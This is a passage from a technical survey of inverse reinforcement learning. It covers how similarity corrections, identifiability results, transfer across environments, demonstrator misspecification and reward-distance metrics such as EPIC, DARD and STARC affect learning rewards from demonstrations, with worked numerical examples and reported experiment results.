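Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, applied the idea to recordings of real drivers at roundabouts. Their program generated alternative trajectories, divided the feature space into equal bins, and resampled so that each bin held roughly the same number of trajectories, which evens out the density without a kernel.

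| | Average distance from the driver's path | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Driving freely, original samples | 0.26 m | −259.1 |
| Driving freely, evened out | 0.21 m | −239.0 |
| Merging, original samples | 0.067 m | −557.3 |
| Merging, evened out | 0.072 m | −516.0 |

Evening out the samples improved the likelihood in both settings, but it made predicted paths more accurate only when drivers were travelling freely. The likelihoods are also harder to interpret because they depend on which alternatives are in the sample. The test supports correcting for an uneven sample. However, the unevenness came partly from the program that generated the alternatives, so the test provides little evidence about how drivers weigh similar options.

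Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, found the same problem in rewards learned from pairwise comparisons of chatbot answers. The standard method ranks answers by their average win rate against the others, so adding copies of one answer helps whichever answers usually beat it. They prove that adding a near-copy can substantially change the learned reward, however close the copy is.

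Their remedy weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that is closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. If the space is a unit square with answers at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last answer at (0.9, 1) gives the copy a weight of 0.395 and reduces the original's to 0.025. Together they have a weight of 0.42, so the other two answers lose little weight. They prove that with this weighting, a sufficiently close copy has only a small effect on the learned reward.

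Procaccia and colleagues also tried both methods on descriptions of Paris, using a language model in place of human judges. Adding near-copies changed the standard method's highest-scoring topic from romance to art but barely changed the weighted method's rewards. They present this as a single illustration and draw no conclusion about how common the problem is in practice.

### Dependence on features and bandwidth

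One objection to LESS is that the inferred reward now depends on the choice of features and bandwidth. The grid study shows how much the features matter. All the good routes had the same length and avoided the obstacle. If those were the only features, all four routes in the second group would have been identical, and LESS would have predicted 0.25 for the left-hand route. To predict anything near 0.475, LESS needs a feature that separates left from right, even if the person doesn't care which side they take.

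Bobu and colleagues simulated a version of this problem in which people also judged similarity by a path's average position, but the robot did not know this. LESS still inferred the reward better than the Boltzmann model did, but the researchers advise taking the result "with a grain of salt". If people noticed a difference between every pair of options, they would behave much as the Boltzmann model predicts, and using LESS could make inference worse. The researchers also point out that LESS can compare whole trajectories instead of using features, although someone must then choose how to measure the distance between trajectories.

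The proposed automatic choice of bandwidth is the value of σ that maximises the sum of log D(τ) over a sample of trajectories. As printed, the formula includes each trajectory's similarity to itself, which grows without limit as σ approaches zero, so maximising the sum pushes σ towards zero. The usual solution is to leave that term out. Even then, the bandwidth depends on how the sampled trajectories are spread out, which may have little to do with which ones a person would consider alike.

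### Learning from trajectories of unknown origin

Similarity can also help when demonstrations are scarce but other recordings are plentiful, such as when a researcher has one trip by an expert driver and many by drivers of unknown skill. In *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Audiffren, Valko and colleagues use the other recordings to adjust the reward without treating them as demonstrations. They presented the method, MESSI, at a conference in 2015, and a copy posted online in 2026 contains no newer experiments.

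MESSI starts from the maximum-entropy log-likelihood L(θ) of the demonstrations and subtracts a penalty for giving similar trajectories different returns:

maximise L(θ) − λ C(θ)

C(θ) = (1 / 2(l + u)) Σ s(τ, τ′) (θ · f(τ) − θ · f(τ′))²

Here l is the number of demonstrations, u is the number of other recordings, and the sum covers all pairs of trajectories from both groups. The parameter λ sets the strength of the penalty. Audiffren and colleagues' generic similarity function is

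s(τ, τ′) = exp( −‖f(τ) − f(τ′)‖² / 2σ )

For example, suppose the commuting driver takes the motorway, with features (2, 0), and an unknown driver's trip has one extra turn, giving features (2, 1). With σ = 5, the similarity is e^−0.1 = 0.90. A reward that subtracts 2 for each turn adds 0.90 × 2² = 3.6 to the sum for this pair, while one that subtracts 0.4 adds 0.14. The penalty is therefore lower for the smaller weight, whether or not that weight is closer to the true one.

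With this similarity function, the penalty therefore works much like a limit on the size of the weights, especially for features that vary between similar recordings. Audiffren and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty reduces to an ordinary limit on the weights if the recordings are spread evenly over all possible trajectories and σ is small. They did not compare MESSI with such a limit, so it is unclear how much the recordings contributed. Their printed update rule also doesn't match the objective, because it adds the squared difference in returns to the weights instead of following the penalty's gradient.

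Audiffren and colleagues tested the generic function on a simulated four-lane highway and a 16-by-16 grid, usually with one demonstration and 20 other recordings. The highway demonstrator always kept to the left, although the true reward penalised only collisions and leaving the road. MESSI did better than maximum-entropy IRL when at least 15% of the other recordings came from a policy that followed the true reward, and worse when none did. They also ran ordinary maximum-entropy IRL with all the recordings treated as demonstrations, which gave worse results than MESSI.

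For a third task, crossing a small grid with a pit in the middle, they designed a similarity function by hand:

s(τ, τ′) = exp( −|n − n′| )

where n and n′ are the numbers of times the two trajectories change direction. A trajectory that follows the edge turns only once, whichever way round the pit it goes. The single demonstration went anticlockwise, so its features had little in common with those of a clockwise route. Counting turns makes the two safe routes similar, which gives the algorithm much of the solution.

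MESSI's advantage was larger on this task, and Audiffren and colleagues conclude that hand-made similarity functions work better but that generic ones still help. However, they never tried both kinds on the same task, so the task itself could explain the larger advantage. They also describe MESSI as robust to the choice of similarity function, but warn that it would do worse than maximum-entropy IRL if similarity did not vary smoothly with the features. When little is known about which trajectories are alike, they recommend a function that treats only very close ones as similar.

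## Different rewards that explain the same behaviour

Very different rewards can fit the same demonstrations, even if the demonstrations are unlimited. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which changes to a reward leave a demonstrator's behaviour unchanged. This ambiguity is usually harmless if an agent trained on the inferred reward stays in the demonstrator's environment, but it can reverse the agent's choices in other environments.

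### Changes that demonstrations cannot reveal

Suppose the reward r(s, a, s′) can depend on the next state s′ as well as on the current state and the action.

**Positive scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number. This multiplies every policy's return by that number too, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

**Potential shaping** picks any function Φ of the state, with Φ = 0 where runs end, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward. Over a run of T steps, the additions come to

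[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every term in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. Φ is zero at the end of the run, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. For example, let γ be 0.9 and let Φ be 2 at home, 5 at a café, 1 in a park and 0 at work. Walking to work through the café adds 2.5 and then −5, which is discounted to −4.5. Walking through the park adds −1.1 and then −1, which is discounted to −0.9. Both routes' returns change by −2, so the difference between them stays the same.

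**Redistribution** raises the reward for one possible next state and lowers it for another, while keeping the average reward for each action the same. An agent can choose its action but not which next state follows, so only the average affects its behaviour.

The rest of the ambiguity in the reward depends on the demonstrator. Skalse and colleagues define a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator by the value of each action instead of the return of each trajectory, and prove that a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator leaves the same ambiguity.

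| Change to the reward | Optimal demonstrator | Boltzmann-rational demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | hidden | visible if the temperature is known |
| Potential shaping | hidden | hidden |
| Redistribution | hidden | hidden |
| Any other change that keeps the same best actions | hidden | visible |

The last row makes a large difference. If one action is worth 1 and another 0.8, an optimal demonstrator always takes the first, and would do the same if the second were worth −100. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with a temperature of 1 takes the first action 55% of the time when the second is worth 0.8 and practically always when it is worth −100, so its mistakes can be used to infer how much better one action is than another.

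Demonstrations also don't determine the reward in places the demonstrator can never reach. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend these results to continuous states and actions. There too, shaping and changes on never-visited sets are the only changes to the reward that don't affect maximum-entropy demonstrations.

### Go or stay

Suppose an agent makes a single choice. The action "go" leads to X or Y with equal chance, and "stay" pays 0.8. Two rewards explain a demonstrator who prefers to go:

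| | Reward at X | Reward at Y | Value of "go" at even odds | Value of "go" if it always leads to X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second reward | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

At even odds, "go" is worth 1 under both rewards, so no number of demonstrations at those odds can distinguish them. If "go" now always leads to X, going is still better under the first reward, but staying is better under the second. If the first reward is the true one, an agent that has learned the second will stay and receive 0.8 instead of 2, a loss of 1.2.

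The error has no upper limit. A reward of 100 at X and −98 at Y also averages 1, and would make "go" worth 100 in the new environment. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, wherever the dynamics have changed, one can choose any values for the actions and find a reward that produces them while still fitting the original behaviour perfectly. This result depends on allowing the reward to vary with the next state.

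Comparisons between outcomes can sometimes identify the right reward without a second environment, because someone who compares an outcome at X with one at Y directly reveals which is better. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons between fragments of trajectories determine the reward of every possible transition, provided people's errors follow the Boltzmann rule exactly.

### How AIRL separates reward from shaping

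Shaping can lead to the wrong behaviour when the environment changes, even if the reward ignores the next state. Suppose a robot can go left to a room with a prize or right to an empty room, and the true reward is 1 for reaching the prize. A reward that gives 0 for reaching the prize, 0 for going left and −1 for going right leads to the same choice. If someone swaps the rooms, the robot goes right under the true reward but still goes left, away from the prize, under the other one.

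The designers of adversarial IRL (AIRL) set out in 2017 to learn rewards that would survive such changes. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they split the function f inside the classifier into two networks:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the reward, which depends only on the current state, and h accounts for the shaping. For the robot, g can assign 1 to the prize room and h can estimate each room's value. The difference between left and right then comes entirely from h. After training, the user keeps g and discards h.

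They proved that g equals the true reward plus a constant if training succeeds and three conditions hold:

- The true reward depends only on the state. A demonstrator who also cares about effort or fuel breaks this condition.
- The dynamics are deterministic. In the go-or-stay example, both candidate rewards depend only on the state reached, so making g depend on the state alone does not separate them.
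- The dynamics are "decomposable", which means that the sum of a function of the current state and a function of the next state reveals both functions, up to a constant. This fails if every move takes the agent from a black square to a white one or back. A bonus on white squares then adds the same amount to all runs of equal length from a given start, so demonstrations cannot reveal it. An agent that later becomes able to stand still would stay on a white square to collect it.

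They also proved the converse. If the true reward depends only on the state, any reward that gives the right policy under all possible dynamics must differ from it by a function of the state alone.

In small random environments with 16 states, the state-only version of AIRL recovered the true reward. On simulated control tasks with unchanged dynamics, AIRL did about as well as Ho and Ermon's method. When the team changed the dynamics and trained new policies, the state-only rewards still produced optimal or near-optimal behaviour, while methods that did not account for shaping failed. State-only rewards transferred less well in Ni and colleagues' test on the damaged ant.

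### Choosing which environments to observe

Demonstrations in a second environment can distinguish the two rewards where a restriction on the reward cannot. If "go" leads to X 90% of the time there, it is worth 1.8 under the first reward and 0.2 under the second, so a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses it 73% of the time under the first and 35% under the second. But if "go" leads to X only 51% of the time, those rates are about 55.5% and 54.5%, and it takes thousands of demonstrations to tell them apart.

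Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour formalized the need for demonstrations from contrasting environments in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Demonstrations under two sufficiently different dynamics give a reward that transfers to any dynamics, while demonstrations from a single environment guarantee transfer only to small changes in dynamics. Rawat and Rust describe a related proof that environments with linearly independent transition matrices guarantee transfer even if part of the reward remains unknown.

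Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which environments to use when demonstrations are hard to obtain. Their algorithm first cycles through every available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then calculates how much changing each part of the reward would change the demonstrator's policy in each environment, and requests the next demonstration where this effect would be most informative about the parts that are still uncertain. In the go-or-stay example, a demonstration with a 90% chance of X gives more than a thousand times as much information about the difference between X and Y as one with a 51% chance.

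They prove that, after the first phase, the largest loss in any available environment shrinks roughly as

d\* d / N

where N is the number of demonstrations, d is the number of independent parts of the reward that the environments can jointly reveal, and d\* measures how noisy the demonstrations are relative to the information they carry. The number of environments affects only the length of the first phase. For an environment outside the available set, the bound has an extra term for parts of the reward that none of the observed environments reveal, and further demonstrations cannot reduce it. The proof assumes a reward linear in known features and a maximum-entropy demonstrator.

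One experiment used 100 demonstrations and sets of ten generated environments, each with 20 states. The results were tested in 1,000 unseen environments. In the "even" sets, all the environments differed from one another by a similar amount. In the "uneven" sets, some were near-duplicates and others were unlike the rest. The table gives the largest loss, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Even | Uneven |
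|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after cycling | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| An earlier active method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the even sets, nearly all the benefit came from seeing several environments, and choosing among them added little. Choosing them mattered more in the uneven sets. The version without the first phase did best in both kinds of set, although the guarantee does not cover it. In the last two rows, copying the policy did better than learning a reward in one environment, so a reward learned that way may not transfer well.

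On sets of 100 random mazes, active choice from the start needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling achieved with 100. The algorithm often picked unsolvable mazes. When every goal was walled off, the demonstrator wandered at random, which showed that the other squares were all worth the same.

### Pooling several agents

Often the researcher cannot change the environment but can watch many agents in it. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a city that plans to close a train line and wants to predict where each commuter will go. One person's trips cover only a few stations, but other people's trips cover the rest.

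Their method assumes that every agent's choices combine a small number k of shared patterns. For agent i, the tendency to take action a in state s is

Θᵢ(s, a) = Wᵢ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + Wᵢₖφₖ(s, a)

All agents share the patterns φ, but each agent has its own weights W. A commuter's weights, learned at familiar stations, can therefore be used to predict what that commuter would do at a station only other people have used. The computationally intensive step of converting behaviour into reward needs to run only k times, however many agents there are.

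Pooling demonstrations from several agents does not remove the ambiguity from shaping, because all the agents face the same dynamics. Tran and colleagues remove it by assuming that, in every state, a fixed weighted average of the rewards for the available actions equals a known number. One such assumption is that doing nothing always gives zero reward. If the assumption is wrong, the learned reward can fail to transfer, however many agents the researcher observes.

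Under that assumption, the error in the estimated tendencies provably shrinks roughly as √(k/n)/c, where k is the number of patterns, n is the number of observed decisions and c measures coverage. Coverage is positive only if the agents who visit each state show all the patterns between them. Observing a thousand commuters who behave almost identically at a station may therefore be less useful than observing a few who behave differently from one another.

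The team learned each agent's reward using 500 decisions from each of 128 agents, then compared it with the true reward in states that agent had never visited. The correlations were 0.88 in a driving simulation, 0.53 in a navigation task and 0.78 in a simulated recommender system. Fitting each agent separately gave lower correlations of 0.74, 0.39 and 0.18.

They tested transfer only in the recommender, by offering users less and less of their favourite genre. The pooled rewards continued to perform well as users spent more time in unfamiliar states, but the returns of two other methods fell by about 17 percentage points for each additional tenth of their time that users spent there. In the other two simulations, ordinary runs already exposed the features that mattered, so plausible changes did not provide a clean test of transfer. They have not yet tried the method on records of real people.

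### Fitting the old and new environments together

The usual way to transfer a reward is to learn it in the source environment, then freeze it and find a policy for the target environment. Any fitting error from the first step becomes part of the reward in the second. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) instead solves the equations for both environments at once. This method needs expert demonstrations from the source and ordinary records of transitions from the target, and it again resolves the ambiguity by assuming a known reward for a reference action.

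The two approaches give the same answer with unlimited data. When data is limited, solving jointly cancels the direct effect of the first stage's fitting error and leaves only terms on the order of that error squared. Solving jointly does not remove errors in the estimated dynamics of either environment. For both approaches, the paper's bound on the squared error in the target values shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. The bound on regret, the true return lost compared with the best policy, shrinks only with the fourth root, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

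They tested the methods in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight treatments, using 2,500 episodes from the source and 25,000 from the target. A third method started from the two-stage solution and learned a joint correction to it. These are the results for the lowest of three target temperatures:

| | Two-stage | Joint | Two-stage with joint correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error in state values | 83.4 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
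| Squared error in the reward | 5.6 | 4.8 | 18.6 |
| Regret | 0.171 | 0.168 | 0.168 |

Joint fitting reduced the error in the values by 92% but regret by only 2%. It would help a hospital forecast how patients would fare, but would barely change the treatments the hospital chose. The corrected version had more than three times the reward error of the two-stage method but slightly lower regret, so a larger reward error does not always lead to worse decisions.

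### When the demonstrator model is wrong

All these guarantees assume that the researcher knows how the demonstrator turns rewards into choices. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) determined which mistakes about this still lead to a learned reward with the same optimal policies as the true one, and which still lead to one that ranks all policies in the same order.

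| Assumed model | Same optimal policies if… | Same ranking of all policies if… |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | the model is exactly right | never guaranteed |
| Boltzmann-rational | the demonstrator sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | only the temperature is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | no simple description is known | only the weight on entropy is wrong |

The Boltzmann model is therefore the safest of the three for someone who only needs the best policy. It works with any pattern of errors in which good actions remain the most common, and a wrong temperature only rescales the reward, which doesn't change the best policy.

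None of the three is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose an option gives a true reward of 1 now and nothing later, and the alternative gives nothing. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 could infer that the option gives −899 now and 1,000 one step later, because 0.9 × 1,000 − 899 = 1. That reward fits the demonstrations perfectly. But if the actual discount factor is 0.89, the option is worth 890 − 899 = −9 under the learned reward, so an agent that optimises that reward chooses the alternative. Shaping a reward with one discount factor leaves the demonstrator's behaviour unchanged only if the demonstrator uses the same factor.

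Wrong beliefs about the dynamics cause the same problem through redistribution. If an observer thinks that "go" leads to X half the time and to Y otherwise, rewards of 102 for X and −100 for Y average 1. If the real chance of X is 49%, they average −1.02, and the agent stays. Skalse and Abate's proof covers any demonstrator model whose predicted behaviour is unchanged by shaping and redistribution, which includes nearly every sensible one.

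In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would still lead to similar policies. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that this is not guaranteed. They measured error as a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1 and ignores scaling, shaping and redistribution. However small the mistake in the discount factor or the dynamics, no bound on this error below 0.5 holds for every reward. They describe rewards at a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but by their formula the angle between them is 60 degrees, on a scale where 90 means unrelated and 180 means opposite.

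Small errors in the observed policy can be even worse, producing distances arbitrarily close to 1. If a demonstrator chooses one action 50.1% of the time and another 49.9%, a tiny error reverses the inferred preference. The distance ignores the size of the reward, so this reversal scores as a total failure, even though a nearly indifferent demonstrator loses very little from the wrong choice.

Learning the demonstrator model from the same data does not solve the problem. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone is generally not enough to infer both the model and the reward. For example, someone who always maximises a reward acts exactly like someone who always minimises its negative.

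### Worst cases and typical errors

Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also constructed small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but they argue these cases are adversarial. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the demonstrator model. They checked this on control tasks with simulated and human data. If they are right, improving the demonstrator model also improves the inferred reward.

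Skalse and Abate object that the bound assumes strong log-concavity, which may not hold in practice, and a single best-fitting reward, which usually doesn't exist because shaping produces other rewards that fit equally well. They also object to measuring error by the plain distance between rewards, since two rewards can be close by that measure and still rank policies in opposite orders.

The two results are compatible because the assumptions behind the bound exclude the rewards that cause the worst errors. An algorithm biased towards small rewards would never choose −899 and 1,000 when a reward of 1 fits equally well. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards could remove some of their counterexamples, as long as the true reward is still allowed. Villin and colleagues restrict the reward to bounded combinations of known features, and find that a demonstrator who departs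 from the assumed model adds an error proportional to the demonstrator's suboptimality.

Ordinary human habits can still cause substantial errors without any adversary. The experiments in *Human irrationality* (2021) include a simulated person who looks at most four steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward without seeing a larger one further away. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be much better. Across random environments and a driving task, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed inference far more than irrationality the observer knew about. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite experimental evidence that the error falls as the demonstrator model improves, as Hong and Bhatia's bound predicts.

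## Measuring the distance between two reward functions

Skalse and Abate measured errors in a learned reward using a distance that comes from research on comparing reward functions directly. When the true reward is known, as it is in most experiments, researchers can use such a distance to measure how far a learned reward is from it without training a policy on either.

### Why subtraction misleads

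Suppose a robot moves between a hall and a kitchen, with a discount factor of 0.5, and the true reward is 1 for every step that ends in the kitchen. Here are that reward and three others:

| Step | True reward | Shaped copy | Opposite | Staying only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen to kitchen | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

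The shaped copy adds potential shaping with Φ = 4 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall, so it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Yet the Euclidean distance between their columns (the square root of the summed squared differences) is 4.9, while the opposite reward is only 2.8 from the true reward. The distance also depends on the scale of the rewards. Dividing every number in the true and opposite columns by 100 reduces the distance between them to 0.03, although one still reverses every preference of the other.

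### EPIC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed the equivalent-policy invariant comparison, or EPIC, which they believed was the first method to evaluate rewards numerically without training a policy. It has two steps. The first converts each reward to a canonical form that is the same for all shaped versions of it:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

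S, A and S′ stand for a state, an action and a next state drawn independently at random. The three averages are therefore the average reward for leaving s′, for leaving s, and for any move. Raising Φ(s) lowers both the reward for leaving s and the average R(s, A, S′) by the same amount. The formula subtracts that average, so the change cancels. Changes to Φ(s′) also cancel.

In the shaped copy, with both rooms equally likely, leaving the hall pays 1.5 on average, leaving the kitchen pays −2.5, and the average over all moves is −0.5. The canonical rewards are:

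- Hall to hall: 0 + 0.5 × 1.5 − 1.5 + 0.25 = −0.5
- Hall to kitchen: 3 + 0.5 × (−2.5) − 1.5 + 0.25 = 0.5
- Kitchen to hall: −4 + 0.5 × 1.5 + 2.5 + 0.25 = −0.5
- Kitchen to kitchen: −1 + 0.5 × (−2.5) + 2.5 + 0.25 = 0.5

For the true reward, all three averages are 0.5, so the formula simply subtracts 0.5 from each entry and gives the same four numbers.

The second step computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance:

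D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Positive scaling doesn't change the correlation, so it doesn't change the distance either. A correlation of 0.9 gives a distance of 0.22, a correlation of 0 (unrelated rewards) gives about 0.71, and a correlation of −1 gives 1. In the example, the shaped copy is at distance 0 from the true reward and the opposite reward is at distance 1. The staying-only reward has a correlation of 0.83 with the true reward, which gives a distance of 0.29.

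In this building, the true reward and the staying-only reward lead to the same best policy, which is to go to the kitchen and stay there. The EPIC distance between them is still above zero because EPIC doesn't use the dynamics. If the robot could not stay in the kitchen for two steps in a row, the best policy under the true reward would be to enter it every other step, while the staying-only reward would be zero whatever the robot did. Gleave and colleagues give a similar example on a three-by-three grid, where two rewards have the same best route unless the floor is slippery. The EPIC distance between those two rewards is 0.27.

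### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

Let G_A(π) be the return of policy π under reward R_A, and let π_A and π_B be optimal policies for R_A and R_B. Gleave and colleagues prove that

G_A(π_A) − G_A(π_B) ≤ 16K ‖R_A‖₂ D(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ)

The left side is the regret from optimising the wrong reward. On the right, ‖R_A‖₂ measures the overall size of the reward, and K measures how well the coverage distribution represents what the two policies do. At every time step, neither policy may make any transition more than K times as often as it occurs in the coverage distribution. If the distribution leaves out a transition that one of the policies makes, no K satisfies this condition and the bound gives no guarantee. The formula does not include the environment's dynamics, so the bound also applies to untested environments, provided that the coverage is broad enough for them.

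The bound is very loose. For the hall and kitchen, with two actions and uniform coverage, K can be as large as 8, and the bound on the regret of the staying-only reward is more than 50, even though no policy can lose more than 2 and the actual regret is zero. The theorem shows that regret goes to zero as the distance does, but it gives little information about regret at a distance of 0.1 or 0.3, so evidence for distances of that size has to come from experiments.

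### EPIC against trained policies

Gleave and colleagues built two simpler distances to compare with EPIC. Episode return correlation (ERC) applies EPIC's distance formula to the returns of whole runs. The nearest-point distance (NPEC) searches the rewards equivalent to the first reward for the one closest to the second. On a task where a point moves along a line, EPIC gave pairs of equivalent rewards a distance below 0.001. On one such pair, NPEC gave 0.58 because its search was inaccurate, and ERC gave 0.56. Shaping changes a run's return by an amount that depends on where the run starts, so random starting points distort ERC. NPEC also took 31 hours for a set of comparisons that EPIC finished in under two hours.

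They then learned rewards for a maze and trained new policies on each, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. They wrote the "mirage" reward by hand to make the distances misleading. It matches the true reward except at one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

| Reward | EPIC, random coverage | EPIC, expert coverage | EPIC, mixed coverage | Return, original maze | Return, altered maze |
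|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences between runs | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the learned rewards, EPIC separates the two that work from the two that fail, whichever coverage is used. The baselines are less stable. NPEC puts the state-only AIRL reward 96 times as far from the true reward as the preference reward under random coverage, but only twice as far under expert coverage. For EPIC, those ratios are about 8 and 5. But the four learned rewards fall into two widely separated groups, so the experiment barely tests whether EPIC can rank rewards of similar quality.

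The mirage reward shows why the coverage condition matters in practice. Random and expert runs rarely reach the remote spot, so the reward looks nearly perfect under EPIC, but a policy trained on it goes there and fails. Mixing expert and random moves exposes the error, because the expert moves take the robot round the wall and the random ones then take it off the usual path.

### DARD: leaving out impossible moves

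The canonical form draws S and S′ independently, so it asks for the reward of moving between any two states, including moves that cannot happen. A hand-written formula has an answer for these. A learned reward has never seen a home robot teleport across a room, and its output there is arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, raised this objection and proposed the dynamics-aware reward distance, or DARD:

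C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″) ]

Here a model of the dynamics generates S′ as a state reachable from s, and S″ as a state reachable from s′. Shaping still cancels, and the second step is the same as in EPIC. Only the last term can involve an impossible move, because S″ is reachable from s′ but not necessarily from S′. Even then, S′ and S″ are usually close together.

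They tested DARD on a task where an agent steers between bouncing balls, and on Reacher, a simulated robot arm. One reward was correct for possible moves and returned random noise for impossible ones. The distances below use random coverage.

| Reward | Balls: EPIC | Balls: DARD | Balls: return | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
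| Noise on impossible moves | 0.64 | 0 | 12.2 | 0.53 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Regression | 0.69 | 0.03 | 12.0 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 82.3 |
| Regression, trained on impossible moves too | 0.01 | 0.01 | 11.9 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 80.4 |
| Preferences | 0.70 | 0.11 | 10.8 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 32.8 |

The fourth row supports the diagnosis. When the training data include impossible moves, EPIC's distance for the balls task falls from 0.69 to 0.01, while the policy's return barely changes. The effect is probably exaggerated in this task, because Wulfe and colleagues chose input features that they knew would go wrong on impossible moves. The effect is smaller on Reacher, but EPIC still ranks the two ordinary learned rewards in the wrong order. DARD ranks them correctly, but its distance rises only from 0.05 to 0.06 while the return drops from 82 to 33, so the size of a DARD distance is a poor predictor of how much performance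 will fall.

DARD worked about as well when Wulfe and colleagues replaced the exact dynamics with a learned model. It worked badly in the maze from the EPIC experiments. When time steps are short and the reward changes smoothly, all the moves available from one place earn nearly the same reward, so comparing them mostly measures noise. Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a regret bound.

### STARC: canonicalise, normalise, measure

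Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, set out a family of distances called standardised reward comparison metrics. Gleave was one of the team. Each has three steps, and the first removes redistribution as well as shaping. One way to do this is to fix any policy, such as the random one, compute its expected return V from each state, and take

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[ R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) ] − V(s)

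where S′ follows the real dynamics. The result is how much better action a is than the fixed policy's usual behaviour in s. It doesn't depend on which next state happens to follow. The second step divides c(R) by its own size, so that scale no longer matters, and the third measures the distance between the two results. Several choices of size and distance are possible. Skalse and Abate take half the straight-line distance, which runs from 0 to 1.

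In the go-or-stay example, "go" leads to X or Y with equal probability and is worth 1 under both candidate rewards, while "stay" is worth 0.8. A random policy averages 0.9, so the canonical values are 0.1 and −0.1 under both rewards, and the distance between the rewards is 0. If "go" always leads to X, the canonical values are 0.6 and −0.6 under the first reward but −0.4 and 0.4 under the second. These are opposites after normalising, so the distance is 1.

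Skalse and colleagues prove two bounds that hold for every metric in the family. Let J₁ be the true return and J₂ the return under the learned reward. The upper bound applies whenever J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁), which means that switching from π₁ to π₂ looks harmless by the learned reward:

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

Suppose we switch from one policy to another that scores at least as well under R₂. The upper bound limits the resulting loss in true return, J₁, to U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂), where the bracket is the gap between the best and worst true returns that any policy can achieve. If U were 2 and the distance 0.05, the loss could not exceed 10% of that gap. Under the lower bound, at least one such switch loses L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂) or more. U and L are positive constants that depend on the environment and the metric but not on the two rewards. The upper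 bound rules out a small distance between rewards that lead to very different results, and the lower bound rules out a large distance between rewards that are equally safe to optimise. Any two distances with both properties agree up to a constant factor, so Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve substantially on theirs.

### Why EPIC lacks these bounds

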